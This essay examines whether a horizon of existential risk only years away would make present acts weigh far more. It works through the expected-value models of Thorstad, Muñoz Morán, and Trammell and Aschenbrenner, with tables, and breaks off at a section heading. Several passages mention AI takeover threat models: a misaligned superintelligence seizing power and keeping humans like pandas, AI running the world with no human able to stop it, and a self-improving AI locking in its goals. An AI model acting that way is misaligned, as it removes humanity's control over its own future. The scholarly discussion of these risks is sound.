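# Does the moral weight of what we do now depend on existential risk ending soon?

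## What does the argument say, and what does it assume?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe in a stated period. Some people, including the head of a leading AI company, think that within a few years humanity will either suffer an existential catastrophe or reach existential security, a lasting state in which existential risk is very low. The horizon is the date by which one of these has happened. If it is close, only people acting today can affect the outcome, and what they do before then seems to matter far more than anything anyone does afterwards.

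Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Existential risk is high now.
2. The horizon is only years away.
3. People can act now in ways that change the odds between catastrophe and existential security.
4. If humanity avoids a catastrophe, the future will be very valuable.
5. So acts before the horizon have far more moral weight than acts after it.
6. So people should change what they choose to do now.

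The moral weight of an act here means the difference it makes to the expected value of everything that follows. It does not include how admirable the act is or whether anyone has a duty to perform it.

### Expected value and a small example

An expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3.

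Suppose, using invented numbers, that the future is worth a million units if humanity avoids catastrophe and nothing if it does not, and that the risk before the horizon is 20%. A small team works for a year and removes one two-thousandth of that risk, lowering it to 19.99%. The gain is 0.0001 × 1,000,000, or 100 units. If the same team starts work after the horizon instead, in a world that has reached existential security and where the whole remaining risk is 0.1%, removing one two-thousandth of the risk gains 0.0000005 × 1,000,000, or half a unit. The team's work then has a two-hundredth of the moral weight, because there is a two-hundredth of the risk to work on. This ratio depends on the numbers chosen, and fuller models of risk over time can make it much smaller or larger.

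Greaves and colleagues do a similar calculation with real estimates. They give humanity a 0.1% chance of lasting the billion years for which the Earth should stay habitable, with ten billion people living in each century, which makes an expected 100 trillion future people. They then take a published estimate that a $20 billion asteroid-deflection system would halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. Multiplying that reduction by 100 trillion gives 50 million expected lives saved, at $400 each.

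This calculation favours acting even though the asteroid risk is tiny and nobody supposes it will end soon. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) lay out what they call the standard argument for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a leading, or the leading, concern in choosing what to do. The argument is that existential risk from technology is worryingly high, that society could reduce it significantly, and that the stakes are enormous and lie mostly in the far future. These claims cover the first, third and fourth steps above, but they don't include a date by which the risk will end. The standard argument compares kinds of act, and concludes that work on existential risk is better in expectation than, for example, distributing bed nets. A near horizon adds a comparison between times, because a cut in risk that someone can make this year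 may not be available in ten years.

### Two ways to reach the horizon

Acts after the horizon lose weight for different reasons depending on whether humanity has died out or become safe. After extinction, nobody remains to act or to be helped, so it is roughly true of human affairs that nothing matters afterwards. After existential security, there may be billions of people to help and plenty to do for them, but very little existential risk left to remove. Only that one kind of opportunity has gone, and a kindness worth one unit to the person who receives it keeps that value.

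Existential catastrophe does not always mean extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Because the loss of potential must be permanent, Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives examples of permanent loss without extinction: a stable global totalitarian regime that never ends, or a misaligned superintelligence that takes power from humanity and keeps some humans alive, much as humans conserve giant pandas. In such a world there would still be people whose suffering someone could relieve, even though humanity had lost its great future.

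The philosopher Toby Ord describes existential security as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". *What is existential security?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that collects Ord's remarks, turns this into a condition on total risk, which must be low when summed over all time. This condition is demanding, because even a risk of one in a thousand per century leaves a civilisation with only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand centuries.

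Even if existential risk ends soon, humanity will still have large choices to make. Ord's plan is for humanity to reach security first, then undertake a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best, and only then try to build it. Two secure worlds could therefore differ enormously in what they achieve. Forethought questions the usual focus on catastrophe, asking whether less drastic improvements to civilisation's long-run course might be worth more in expectation than cuts in existential risk. If so, the moral weight of what we do now depends less on when existential risk ends than the argument assumes.

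### From centuries to years

The idea that the present is a decisive period is older than the current worry about AI, and for most of its history its proponents described a period lasting centuries. In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) pointed out that one species had become able to wipe itself out just as it became able to travel to other planets. That overlap takes up a few centuries of the Earth's 4.5 billion years, so a visitor arriving at a random time would have less than one chance in ten million of arriving during it. "Our leverage on the future is high just now," Sagan wrote. He imagined that on many worlds intelligent life evolves, discovers science and gains immense powers from it. Some civilisations then limit what may be done and pass safely through "the time of perils", while others perish. The phrase is now the usual name for a limited period of high existential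 risk that gives way to very low risk if humanity survives it.

Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher at Oxford, had made a related claim ten years earlier. MacAskill (2020) collects his statements of it in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote "We live during the hinge of history", and hoped that by acting wisely humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period". MacAskill notes that Parfit asserted this in print without arguing for it. Parfit gave some reasons in a 2015 talk. He said there may well be no other intelligent life in the observable universe, in which case only humanity can give rise to a galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years. He also said the danger is greatest now because everyone lives on one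 planet, where a large enough asteroid could kill them all, and that it will ease once people have spread out.

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) added that humanity faces a rising existential risk because its power has grown much faster than its wisdom. Ord estimated the total risk over the coming century at about one in six. Unless humanity reduces that risk, it will very likely suffer an existential catastrophe before long. Ord expected this dangerous period to last "the next few centuries".

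Recent statements about AI shorten this to years. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, borrows a question from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*: how did the aliens survive their technological adolescence without destroying themselves? Amodei thinks humanity is entering that stage now. The essay gives a decent chance that AI will outdo Nobel prizewinners in most fields and work on its own for days or weeks within one or two years, and a very strong chance that it will do so within the next few years. Amodei thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, and expects a "hugely better world" afterward.

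Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, was much gloomier in a November 2026 lecture in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he sees a high risk of AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world and no human could stop them. If development goes as fast as possible, he puts the chance at "something like a coin flip", with meaningful risk in the next six to twelve months.

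These two statements support different parts of the argument. Christiano's forecast is about the arrival of danger, so someone could accept it and still expect the survivors of those three years to face the same risk in the next three. Amodei's picture of a passage into adulthood includes an end to the danger, though he cautions that AI may advance more slowly than he imagines. Here the date of the horizon depends on AI timelines, meaning a probability distribution over when AI reaches a stated level. That level is usually transformative AI, which is AI capable enough to change civilisation dramatically, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress.

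Shortening the period also rules out the route to safety that Sagan and Parfit had in mind, because nobody will build self-sufficient settlements on other planets by 2030. For the period to end within years, there must be a faster route.

### Two routes to a decisive time

MacAskill describes two worldviews on which the present, or a time close to it, could be the most important in history. One is the Time of Perils view, on which we live in a period of unusually high extinction risk. On this view, the period began with nuclear weapons, may become more dangerous with engineered pathogens, and will end when our wisdom catches up with our technology or people settle other planets.

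MacAskill insists that the risk must be "unusually" high now. If the risk will be higher still in some later century, that century may matter more than this one. If the risk stays high forever, preventing extinction this year saves much less, because extinction is likely to follow before long anyway. The second step of the argument, about the horizon, therefore supports the fourth, about the value of the future. People must also be able to lower the risk. MacAskill says that a high risk nobody could reduce would interest historians but wouldn't help anyone decide what to do.

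The other worldview is Value Lock-In. A lock-in is an event after which some values, institutions or distribution of power become effectively permanent. MacAskill associates the view with Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who both expect lock-in to come from AI more intelligent than people. In their view, an AI system able to improve its own intelligence would use each gain to make the next, and might surpass all of humanity combined within days or weeks. Its goals would then determine what happens to every resource within reach. If its makers had managed to align it with human values, those values would determine this instead.

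On this second view, the period of risk can end without anyone dying, and what is at stake is whose values prevail. The view also makes it easier to explain why the period might end soon. A time of perils needs a separate account of why risk should fall once the worst is over, whereas lock-in, if it happens, ends the period by settling whose values prevail. But the view requires strong assumptions about how fast AI improves and how long its control would last.

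### Pivotal times and influential ones

A time can be pivotal, in that history could go either way, without being influential. MacAskill defines influence as the expected good that a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at a given time instead of investing it for later. Ignorance lowers influence, since people who cannot recognise an opportunity cannot turn resources into expected good. MacAskill's example is a hunter-gatherer who had an opportunity to shape humanity's entire future but no way of knowing it. Failing to use a known opportunity does not lower influence. Someone in 1910 who foresaw Hitler's career and could have talked him out of politics was highly influential even if they kept quiet. Influence also differs between people living at the same time. A farmer in the Central African Republic lacks the opportunities open to a rich philanthropist, so MacAskill suggests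 speaking of "person-times".

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, identifies a problem with this. MacAskill says that the probabilities in the definition are those of people today. But people today have hindsight, and by their probabilities the hunter-gatherer's best option would have had enormous expected value after all. Mogensen suggests asking what a person would have done, given their own beliefs, if they had tried to do the most good, and then valuing that act by present-day beliefs. The hunter-gatherer would probably have done something kind but unrelated to that option, so the example would support MacAskill's definition as he intended.

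The distinction between a pivotal time and an influential one matters for the third step, the claim that people can change the odds. If the horizon is three years away, the time is certainly pivotal, but it is influential for a given person only if that person can tell which acts reduce the risk and can perform them. A very near horizon might even lower influence, because it leaves little time to learn what works.

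Leverage is the expected impact of a given effort if a particular scenario comes about, regardless of how likely that scenario is. A project might have great leverage if transformative AI arrives in 2028 but still carry little moral weight, because its author thinks that scenario is improbable.

Mogensen also points out a problem with how MacAskill words the hinge claim, which is that people alive today are among the most influential of an astronomical number who will ever live. Anyone who knew this was true would know that humanity survives, and so would see no urgency in preventing extinction this century. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, a time when survival is in doubt. Mogensen suggests saying instead that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which someone can believe while giving extinction a substantial probability. Similarly, in the fourth step of the argument,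 the value of the future is the expected value of everything that happens *if* humanity avoids a catastrophe, without assuming that it will or won't.

### From moral weight to choice

A large difference in moral weight does not by itself oblige anyone to act. Greaves and Tarsney say explicitly that longtermist claims of this kind rank options by their value and leave open what people ought to do. To connect value to obligation, Greaves and colleagues propose a principle: morality requires the act with the best effects when those effects are much better than the alternatives' and any difference in personal sacrifice is comparatively small. For example, a passer-by need not ruin their clothes to fetch a child's football from a pond, but must do so to save a drowning child. If existential risk ends soon, the effects of acting now may be much larger, but the personal sacrifice is no smaller,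 and it could be considerable for someone who would have to abandon a degree or spend their savings.

The conclusion may also apply to fewer people than it seems to. According to Greaves and Tarsney, the standard argument directly supports only "minimal longtermism", the view that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to existential risk from technology. This view could be true even if the far future has no bearing on most decisions (their example is what to have for breakfast) and even if the resources moved are less than 2% of world output. If existential risk will end soon, the work is more urgent for those who can do it, but the number of people who can do it is no larger.

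Each step of the argument is open to its own challenge:

| Step | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Existential risk is high now | Is it too improbable that anyone alive today lives at so unusual a moment? |
| The horizon is only years away | Would the danger really be over by then? How should uncertainty about the date spread moral weight across the years? |
| People can change the odds | What can one person do within a short window? |
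| The future will be very valuable | How far does the answer change if the future is worth less, or is bad? |
| Acts before the horizon weigh far more | How much more, on explicit models of risk? Does this hold for ordinary good acts, or only for acts that change existential risk? |
| People should change their choices now | Should they bring forward giving, work and personal plans? How much may morality ask of them? |

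## How much more does an act weigh if the danger ends soon?

In the invented example of the small team, which assumed that the danger ends, a year's work before the horizon had two hundred times the moral weight of the same work after it. If the danger instead continues forever at the same level, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth the same as removing a tenth of the risk in any later century that humanity lives to see, so the ratio is one.

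### If the danger never ends

The model behind this result comes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Thorstad called it the Simple Model and extended it in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). The later journal version is *High risk, low reward* (2023). The model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same existential risk, r. It also treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, so nothing of value happens afterwards.

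Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r and gains v. It survives the next century as well with probability (1 − r)² and gains v again, and so on without end. The expected value of the world is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the world is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later risk as it was. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself, plus v(1 − r)/r for the world at the start of the next century, which has the same prospects as the world has today. Those two amounts add up to v/r, so

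value of the cut = fr × v/r = fv

The r cancels out because a higher risk gives people more to remove but shortens the future they are protecting by the same factor. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one century. Thorstad points out that cutting the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, and that lifting several people out of poverty might well be worth more.

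This is a problem for anyone who argues that existential risk is very high and that reducing it must therefore be enormously important. Most of the obvious fixes don't help. One is to measure cuts in percentage points instead of proportions, since getting from 20% to 10% is surely harder than getting from 2% to 1%. But an absolute cut of size f is worth fv/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk, so it is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth a two-hundredth of a century, while the same cut to a 0.2% risk is worth half a century.

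Another repair is to assume that later centuries are worth more than this one. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, a proportional cut in risk is worth fv/r. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². At 20% risk, a 10% cut is then worth 0.5v with linear growth and 4.5v with quadratic growth. At 0.2% risk, it is worth 50v and nearly 50,000v. Growth therefore adds far more to the value of the cut when risk is low. Making the cut permanent isn't enough either. If every century is worth v, cutting a 20% risk by 10% in all of them is worth only five-ninths of v, because humanity still faces an 18% risk each century and won't last long.

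### If the danger lasts for N centuries

What does rescue the pessimist is an end to the danger. In Thorstad's time-of-perils model, the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level, s, for good. A world that has reached safety is worth v(1 − s)/s, by the same sum as before. The value of cutting this century's risk by f becomes

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is the extra value expected during the dangerous centuries, and it cannot exceed v. Any much larger value must come from the second term. The cut raises the chance of surviving this century by fr, but humanity reaches a safe world only if it also survives the other N − 1 dangerous centuries. Each of those centuries multiplies the second term by 1 − r, so the term falls exponentially as N grows. At 20% risk, each additional dangerous century reduces it by a fifth.

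The next table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by 10% when the risk is 20% per century while the danger lasts. The figures come from *High risk, low reward*, with an added column for a danger that lasts one century.

| Risk per century after the danger | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
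| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

After the danger ends, the Simple Model applies again with s in place of r, so a 10% cut is worth 0.1v in every row. Dividing the table's entries by 0.1v shows how many times as much an act weighs now as it would then. With a later risk of 0.1%, the act weighs 160 times as much if the danger lasts 2 centuries, 28 times as much if it lasts 10, and no more if it lasts 50.

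Thorstad's paper illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person has a 64% chance of surviving anyway, and it makes sense to spend heavily on improving that chance if a long and happy life is likely afterwards. If the danger lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to make the remaining days pleasant.

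How long the danger lasts also determines whether a higher estimate of the risk strengthens or weakens the case for acting. The second term depends on r through r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, which is largest when r = 1/N. If the danger lasts ten centuries, the cut is worth most when the risk is 10% per century, and above that it is worth less as the risk rises. If the danger lasts two centuries, the cut is worth most at 50%. If it lasts only one, the value of the cut keeps rising with the risk all the way to 100%, so the common intuition that a greater danger deserves a greater effort is correct.

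The model is less useful for deciding when to act within the dangerous period. Humanity reaches safety only by surviving all N centuries, so its chance of reaching safety is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Raising any one of those chances by the same proportion raises the product by the same amount. A reduction in risk planned for the last dangerous century therefore improves the chance of reaching safety as much as one made now, even allowing for the possibility that humanity dies out before anyone can carry it out. An argument for acting *this year*, rather than at some other time before the horizon, needs a further premise, such as a horizon so close that this year is most of the time left.

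### If the danger ends after one period

People who expect existential risk to be settled within a few years are in effect setting N to one, with a period much shorter than a century. The formula then becomes very simple. The cut raises the chance of survival by fr, and survival leads straight to a safe world, which is worth v/s if we include the current period. So

value of the cut before the horizon = fvr/s

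value of the same proportional cut after it = fv

and the ratio between them is r/s. With a risk of 20% before the horizon and 0.1% after it, this gives the two hundred of the earlier example. (Someone comparing the two options from before the horizon should also multiply the later one by 80%, the chance that anybody will be there to take it, which raises the ratio to 250.) The value v has dropped out, so people can disagree about how good a century of civilisation is and still agree on the ratio.

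Preventing a catastrophe matters just as much after the horizon as before it. Survival is worth v/s in both periods, so removing a percentage point of risk is worth v/(100s) in either. At s = 0.1%, that is ten centuries of human life per point. Before the horizon there are twenty points to remove, worth 200v in all. Afterwards people can do less good because only a tenth of a point is left, and removing all of it is worth v.

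The ratio r/s assumes that a given effort achieves the same *proportional* cut in risk before and after the dangerous period ends. If an effort that removes 1% of the risk now could remove half of the small risk that remains later, because later people are richer or understand the problem better, the ratio would be fifty times smaller. If the remaining risk is harder to reduce, the ratio would be larger. None of these models can show which is the case, since all of them take f as given.

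Five-year periods suit a horizon a few years away. Suppose the risk is 20% in the current period and 0.01% in every later one, and someone's work removes 1% of the current risk. That raises humanity's chance of surviving the period by 0.2 percentage points. A civilisation with a risk of 0.01% every five years can expect to last 10,000 periods, or 50,000 years, so the work adds an expected 100 years (0.2% of 50,000). The same proportional cut one period later would add 1% of five years, or about 18 days, so the earlier work is worth 2,000 times as much.

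These numbers depend on both how low the later risk is and how soon the danger ends. If the later risk is ten times higher, at 0.1% every five years, the work is worth ten years instead of a century. If the later risk is as low as first assumed but the danger continues at 20% for twenty periods instead of one, the work is worth about a year and a half, because humanity then has only about a 1% chance of surviving the dangerous periods.

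### Years, filters and how long an act works

The five-year calculation holds everything constant except for one drop in risk. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán built a more flexible model because models based on centuries could not handle questions such as AI timelines. The new model works in years, accepts any sequence of risks and values, and adds a variable called persistence, which is the number of years for which an act keeps the risk down. A law restricting computing power for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, whereas a shield in space against asteroids might work for thousands of years.

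In one worked example, the risk of extinction is about 0.22% per year for a century, which adds up to 20%, and then 0.01% per year until the universe ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the first five years raises the expected length of the future from about 5,117 years to about 5,145, so the act is worth 28.6 years of a world like ours. This is much less than the act in the five-year calculation is worth, even though that act removes only a hundredth of the annual risk instead of half. The value is lower here because the same 20% danger is spread over a hundred years, and five years of work can address only a small part of it.

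The report goes on to compare four paths that risk might take, using an act that lowers risk by one part in ten thousand. If each year of civilisation has the same value and the act works for five years, its worth in years of civilisation is as follows:

| Path of risk | Value of the act |
|---|---|
| Constant forever | 0.0005 years (about 4 hours) |
| Falling steadily towards a low level | 0.0005 years (about 5 hours) |
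| Time of perils | 0.0089 years (about 3 days) |
| Two dangerous periods with a safer one between | 0.0073 years (just under 3 days) |

The act is worth about 18 times as much under the time of perils as under constant risk. Thorstad's formula gives a similar figure for the rates in the worked example, because 0.22% is about 22 times 0.01% and humanity has about an 80% chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous century. So r/s remains a good guide in a model with yearly steps, once it is multiplied by that chance of survival.

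The path with two dangerous periods covers the possibility that the danger returns. Muñoz Morán calls such periods great filters, and gives escaping a dying sun or meeting hostile aliens as examples of later ones. In this comparison, a second filter lowers the value of acting now by less than a fifth, because on the report's assumptions humanity will probably survive it too, and because some of the value comes before it. But for an act that works for 2,000 years, a second filter raises the value from 0.31 years to 0.38, since there is more risk for the act to remove. A long series of severe filters, however, would amount to Thorstad's fifty dangerous centuries.

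Steadily falling risk gives the argument less support. On the report's default settings, an act today carries hardly more weight under a gradual decline than under constant risk. The large ratios arise only if the risk falls far and soon.

How long an act's effects last also matters. Under the time of perils hypothesis, an act that works for 50 years is worth about ten times as much as one that works for five, but extending its effects from 50 years to 500 only doubles its value or a little more. Muñoz Morán doubts that effects often last beyond 50 years, because politics and technology change, and because someone else would probably have done something similar in the meantime. This objection is much weaker if the horizon is five years away, because an act needs to keep working only until then. A law that the next government will repeal may be just as good as a permanent one.

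The choice of value path affects the totals much more than any of this. Under the time of perils, the five-year act is worth about six million times as much if value grows with the cube of time, as it might if people spread through space. Muñoz Morán also proves that the expected value of the future stays finite on all the value paths in the report, as long as risk settles at some level above zero. If the later risk falls to zero quickly enough, the expected value can grow without limit, and only a physical end to the universe would cap it.

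### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad thinks existential risk is unlikely to fall far enough, soon enough, and has since argued that well-known estimates of the value of reducing it depend on such a fall without making this clear. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) examines a calculation by Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, there will be 10 quadrillion future lives, so reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point should be worth a hundred million of them. This holds only if the reduction applies to *cumulative* risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time in those billion years. Thorstad points out that for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million, some 100,000 times lower than the 20% that many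 people believe in. A seemingly tiny reduction in cumulative risk therefore requires an immense reduction in risk per century.

That conclusion follows if the risk is the same in every century. If the danger is confined to this century, and humanity then has an even chance of lasting the billion years, gaining Bostrom's hundred million lives requires cutting this century's risk by only one in fifty million. The dispute over the arithmetic is therefore about whether the danger will end.

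Thorstad's second example shows the same thing in dollars. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion to reduce biological risks by 1% could cost as little as 12.5 cents per year of life saved. They left out every other way humanity might die out. With a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $50, and if the spending reduces the risk only in this century, as seems more realistic, it rises to $250. Good global health charities save a year of life for about $100. But if the total risk falls to 0.1% after this century, the same spending costs $1.25 per year of life, two hundred times less. Each of Thorstad's corrections is sound, but if the danger ends soon, most of their combined effect is reversed.

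Critics have mainly objected that Thorstad reasons from a single model when we ought to spread our belief over several. Rendall, in *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), starts from the Stern Review on climate change, which assumed a 0.1% risk of extinction per year. That seems reasonable over one century, when it gives humanity about a 90% chance of survival, but over 10,000 years it leaves less than one chance in 22,000, which seems much too low. Rendall blames the assumption of a fixed rate. Nuclear war is a danger for as long as the weapons exist, so the risk accumulates, but building superintelligent AI may be a danger humanity faces only once. The rate is also uncertain. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high, and if we treat the two rates as equally likely, the expected future is about 5,500 years. Averaging the rates first would give only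 about 1,800. Uncertainty about risk lengthens the expected future because the low-risk possibilities contribute most of the years.

Rendall suggests a credence of 5% or 10% that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. The blog post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes the point more aggressively. If there is a 10% chance that a state of almost no risk is possible, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills us on the way there, Thorstad's considerations reduce the value of preventing a catastrophe by a factor of a hundred. That reduction hardly matters if the future might hold 10⁵² people.

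This reply rebuts the claim that reducing existential risk has only modest value, but it needs a stronger assumption, as one of the post's readers noticed. The original case for reducing the risk assumed only a dangerous technology and a large future. The repaired case also assumes that the technology would, in good hands, remove almost every other danger, and people who don't believe in superintelligence have little reason to accept that. A factor of a hundred may also be trivial next to 10⁵², but it isn't trivial to anyone reluctant to let very small chances of very large populations decide what they do.

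Comparing acts before and after the horizon doesn't require such populations. Suppose someone has credence p that the danger will end after the current five-year period, with the risks used earlier, and otherwise expects it to continue forever. If it continues, a 1% cut is worth 18 days whether it is made now or later. All of the present's extra weight therefore comes from the worlds with a horizon, where the ratio is 2,000. An act now weighs about 1 + 2,000p times as much as the same proportional cut later. At Rendall's 10%, that is about 200. In a separate report, Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that may be needed for AI to bring about a lasting end to the danger, and suggests that a credence below 1% would be reasonable. At 1% the ratio is 21, and at 0.1% it is 3.

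## Would the danger really be over within a few years?

Acts before the horizon carry their extra weight only if something brings existential risk down within years and then keeps it down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work out what keeping it down requires. Their hazard rate, δ, is the chance per year of a human-caused existential catastrophe. If X is the area under the curve of δ from now on, then

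chance that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe = e^(−X)

If the area under the hazard-rate curve is 0.1, humanity has a 90% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. If the area is 1, the chance is 37%. If the hazard rate settles at any level above zero, the area is infinite and the chance is zero. The area is also infinite if the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, halving whenever the elapsed time doubles. A low constant risk can still allow a very long future, as in the earlier models, but the catastrophe eventually happens.

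### Dangers that last and dangers that pass

Rendall's contrast between nuclear war and the building of superintelligent AI matches a standard distinction between state risks and transition risks, also called step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, builds up the longer people stay in some condition. A transition risk comes from moving to a new condition and is over once humanity has made the move. The reference entry *state vs step risk*, written for the effective altruism community, infers that most existential risk is transition risk, because human-made risks are much larger than natural ones and tend to be transition risks, while natural risks tend to be state risks. That inference is shaky, because nuclear weapons are human-made and still dangerous eighty years after the transition to having them.

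A transition risk can end even if nobody becomes wiser or better governed. If the danger from AI lies in the passage to systems more capable than people, and that passage takes five years, the danger is over in five years. This is the simplest argument that existential risk will end soon, but it fails if other dangerous transitions follow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a "Russian roulette" model by the economist Charles Jones, in which every new technology is an experiment with its own chance of disaster. If ten such experiments lie ahead and each has a 2% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving all ten is 82%, whether they take ten years or a thousand, assuming that running several at once doesn't make each more dangerous. Rapid progress in AI could therefore end the risk sooner, by bringing the last experiment forward, without making the series any safer.

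For state risks the pace does matter, and faster technological progress can reduce the danger. Suppose the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Moving faster then means spending less time at each dangerous level, which shrinks the area X. Stopping is fatal in the long run, because the hazard rate stays where it is forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. Existential risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repeats one of them would presumably go wrong. In the newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high.

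That result holds only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. In one example, technology pushes the hazard rate up as (1 + t)^k, while safety measures on a fixed timetable push it down as (1 + t)^−2. With k at one half, the area under the hazard curve is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving. With k above 1, the area is infinite and the chance of surviving is zero. A horizon of a few years assumes that AI advances extremely fast, and treaties, inspections and courts seem unlikely to all advance at the same speed.

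### Wisdom, wealth and other planets

Sagan and Ord both expected the time of perils to end when humanity's wisdom catches up with its power. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that neither explains why wisdom should grow so much, or how that would reduce the risk. Bostrom once suggested that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad finds this believable but thinks the change would be far too small to reduce existential risk many times over.

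Ord's version is more ambitious. It treats humanity as a single agent that could acquire virtues such as patience and unity even if individual people stay much as they are. Thorstad tests this on unity. China and India each hold over 15% of the world's people, so if all countries merged into one, the population their governments answer for would grow less than sevenfold. For a country with 5%, it would grow twentyfold. Existential risk would matter more to the government by no more than these factors, and pessimists need risk to fall by much more. As for patience, voters would probably reject a government far more patient than they are.

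The limit of twenty is too strict because it reflects only how much more a united world would care about safety. It leaves out the danger countries create by competing with one another, and a united world would have no arms races. The lack of a timetable is harder to answer, since nobody has given a reason to expect political unity by 2030, or even by 2060.

Economists have a more developed mechanism. Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a draft that was circulating by 2019, divides the workforce between producing consumption goods, C, and producing safety, H. The hazard rate is

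δ = constant × C^ε / H^β

where ε and β set how strongly consumption raises the risk and safety lowers it. As people get richer, a further rise in consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. They therefore move workers into safety. Risk rises at first and later falls, along an inverted U called a Kuznets curve, which some economists also expect pollution to follow. The mechanism can fail. Aschenbrenner notes that if risk grows steeply with the size of the economy and research soon yields diminishing returns, it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe.

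Thorstad counts this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but makes several objections. The pessimists' main worries, rogue AI and engineered pathogens, come from technology rather than consumption. Moving people into safety work may not help either, because safety research has dangers of its own. For example, a system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth can also deflect them towards it, so some of the people most worried about existential risk oppose building one. The model also assumes that society divides its resources in the best way, but safety benefits the whole world, so each country would prefer to let others pay for it.

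Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model meets the first of these objections. Technology, A, now raises the hazard rate directly, and a policy choice, x, sets what share of the possible consumption people allow themselves. Consumption is Ax, and the hazard rate is

δ = constant × A^α × x^β

with β larger than both α and 1. Take α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and policy stays the same, the hazard rate doubles. If society instead holds consumption to 60% of what has become possible, the hazard rate falls by 28% and people still consume 20% more than before. A rich society can therefore buy safety and go on getting richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a planner will choose to do so, even one who cares little about the distant future, if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people grow rich.

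But there is no such planner, and rivalry may matter more than wealth. In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive societies to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they become. The mechanism is also slow. If technology grows at 2% a year, it takes 35 years to double. Only a huge acceleration of growth could make the curve peak and fall within a decade, and AI is the only candidate for causing that.

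Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord estimates the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, and the natural risk at only one in ten thousand, so removing every natural risk would lower the total by less than a thousandth. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could thwart a superintelligent machine in control of the Earth, and thinks people able to release a plague here could probably send it to Mars too. Settlements light years apart would be safer, because they could have years of warning, but Thorstad expects them to take many millennia to establish.

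MacAskill disputes that timing in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). He thinks AI could make widespread space settlement possible surprisingly soon. Small spacecraft carrying an AI and tiny construction robots could leave for every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light, using perhaps a few minutes or hours of the Sun's output. The farthest trips would take tens of thousands of years, but a disaster on Earth after launch could hardly reach the spacecraft.

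### What AI could hold in place

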